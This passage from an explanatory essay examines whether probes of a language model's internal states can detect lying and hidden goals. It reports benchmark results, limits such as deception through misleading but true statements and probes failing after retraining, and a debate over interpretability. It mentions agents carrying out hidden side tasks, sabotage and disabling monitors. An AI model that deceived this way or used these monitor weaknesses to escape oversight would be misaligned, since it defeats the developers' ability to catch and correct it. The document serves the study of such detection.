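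On a set of such tasks called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. On a second set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The differences are small, and the text monitors didn't have access to the agent's reasoning, which the most powerful monitors use. But the probe costs orders of magnitude less to run than the text monitors.

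Their most interesting result involves two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one was trained to have the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the written reasoning removed, a text monitor can't tell them apart. The probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%, at a threshold set on the kind of data it was trained on. It might have detected some difference between the two models unrelated to lying. However, in another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 99.7%.

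This is a strong existence result because the difference must come from the models' internal states. The method would not be reliable enough as an alarm on its own, though. On the million cases in the earlier table, a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 3% would make about 1 alarm in 320 correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that on BashArena's long jobs they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms. A developer can ask such a specific question only after guessing what the agent might be doing. The agents in these tests were also following instructions when they misbehaved.

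A falsehood probe may also miss deception that involves no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

Results on lies that come from training are mixed. *Did You Lie?* tested detectors on 13 reasoning models that had been trained to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was only prompted, but every detector based on internal states or output probabilities did much worse when it had been trained in. The study concludes that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, report success in a hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, perhaps because they used a larger dataset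 and more flexible probes. Both results can be right, since the models and probes differ, but a detector's hit rate on one kind of trained-in lie can't be assumed to hold for another.

Developers have started to adapt probes for commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a diagnostic tool became an active safety monitor, largely because a probe doesn't need a second model to process the whole text again. Google DeepMind's team thinks probes have worked well for detecting misuse by users. Misuse is easier to label than deception, because a person who reads a request can usually tell whether it asks for help with a weapon without knowing what the model represents as true. Good results on misuse are therefore weak evidence that probes can detect lying.

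Any probe in a deployed system also needs retesting when the model changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models received further training that did not use the probes. Afterwards, the probes' mean AUC on new subjects was 0.376.

### How much does a reading have to mean?

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle says a price will rise, she predicts a fall. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own opinions.

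Her method is a good monitor of the market as long as the uncle stays wrong, even if she doesn't know why he is wrong. If he learns about finance, her forecasts will fail without warning. Similarly, a probe can detect lying from a state whose content nobody knows, as long as that state correlates with lying in the cases that come up.

People who respond to an alarm often want to say more than that it went off, and the stronger statements need content.

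| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Someone should check this conversation" | Acceptable hit and false-alarm rates in use |
| "The model's states differ between these lies and honest answers" | A controlled difference that holds on new examples |
| "The model believes that its answer is false" | A state that is about truth and guides the model's behaviour as a belief would |
| "The model intends to deceive" | The belief, and evidence that the model answers as it does because of what the listener will think |

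A probe could justify the first two statements even if it tracked the prescribed answer or the less likely answer. Neither kind of probe would justify the third statement, which also requires meeting standards for belief such as coherence and use.

When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count the character's answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their concern is safety, since a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such answers are deception. A developer building an alarm can decide which answers it should flag, but that decision doesn't establish whether the model believed what it said.

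Knowing what a probe's state represents is useful even to someone who only wants a working alarm, because it helps predict where the alarm will fail. If the state represents breaking instructions, the probe will miss lies that a model was instructed to tell. If it represents what the model takes to be false, instructions shouldn't matter. A developer who had tested the probe thoroughly in every condition wouldn't need this knowledge, but most of the worry about deception concerns conditions that nobody has tested yet.

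### What can interpretability assure?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thinks behaviour isn't enough to go on because a deceptive system will behave well under examination, and he compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei would bet on the full diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years.

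In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is a good existence proof, but the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how often the same tools would lead a team to report a fault in a sound one.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the Othello probes and the paper on labelled deception, once shared this hope but now doubts that interpretability will detect deception reliably. He agrees that behaviour can mislead, but thinks the internal methods have equally serious problems. They reconstruct a model's states with errors and explain only part of what it computes. To rule out deception, researchers would have to show that it isn't in the part they don't understand. He would keep interpretability as one imperfect check among several, since it may catch what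 the others miss.

The best reply to Nanda is that he sets a higher standard than Amodei's stated goal. A tool that detects most problems would be worth having even if it could never certify a model as safe, and Nanda's case is strongest against certification. His case is also partly a forecast, which could be wrong if AI systems make the next breakthrough. The disagreement matters most when a developer wants to release a model because a scan found nothing, since failing to find a problem is weaker evidence than finding one.

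Google DeepMind's team has chosen its goals with that asymmetry in mind, aiming for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security flaw into important code, for example, the team wants to establish whether the model was scheming or confused. That requires evidence about one model on one occasion, so the finding would be much closer to an existence claim than to a guarantee.

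Some researchers argue that even a correct reading of a model's internal representations would change little unless it led to behavioural evidence. Suppose a probe indicates that a model is planning sabotage, but nobody can find anything harmful it has done. Withdrawing the model would be expensive, and the case for it would rest on a method few people can check. On this view, companies and governments will take drastic action only over conduct they can understand, such as an agent caught disabling the system that monitors it.

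One reply is that doctors sometimes treat patients because of an abnormal brain recording, before any outward symptoms appear. They trust the recordings because they have compared many of them with what later happened to the patients. People might come to trust a deception probe in the same way, but only after checking it against many confirmed cases of deception, which Smith and colleagues say researchers lack.

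Internal evidence can help investigators find behaviour to examine. If a probe responds whenever an agent handles backup files, they know which situations to recreate and which logs to read. They can then search for an act that would look like sabotage to anyone. If they find one, they may need the internal evidence again, because a deleted backup looks the same whether the agent meant to destroy it or mistook it for a temporary file.
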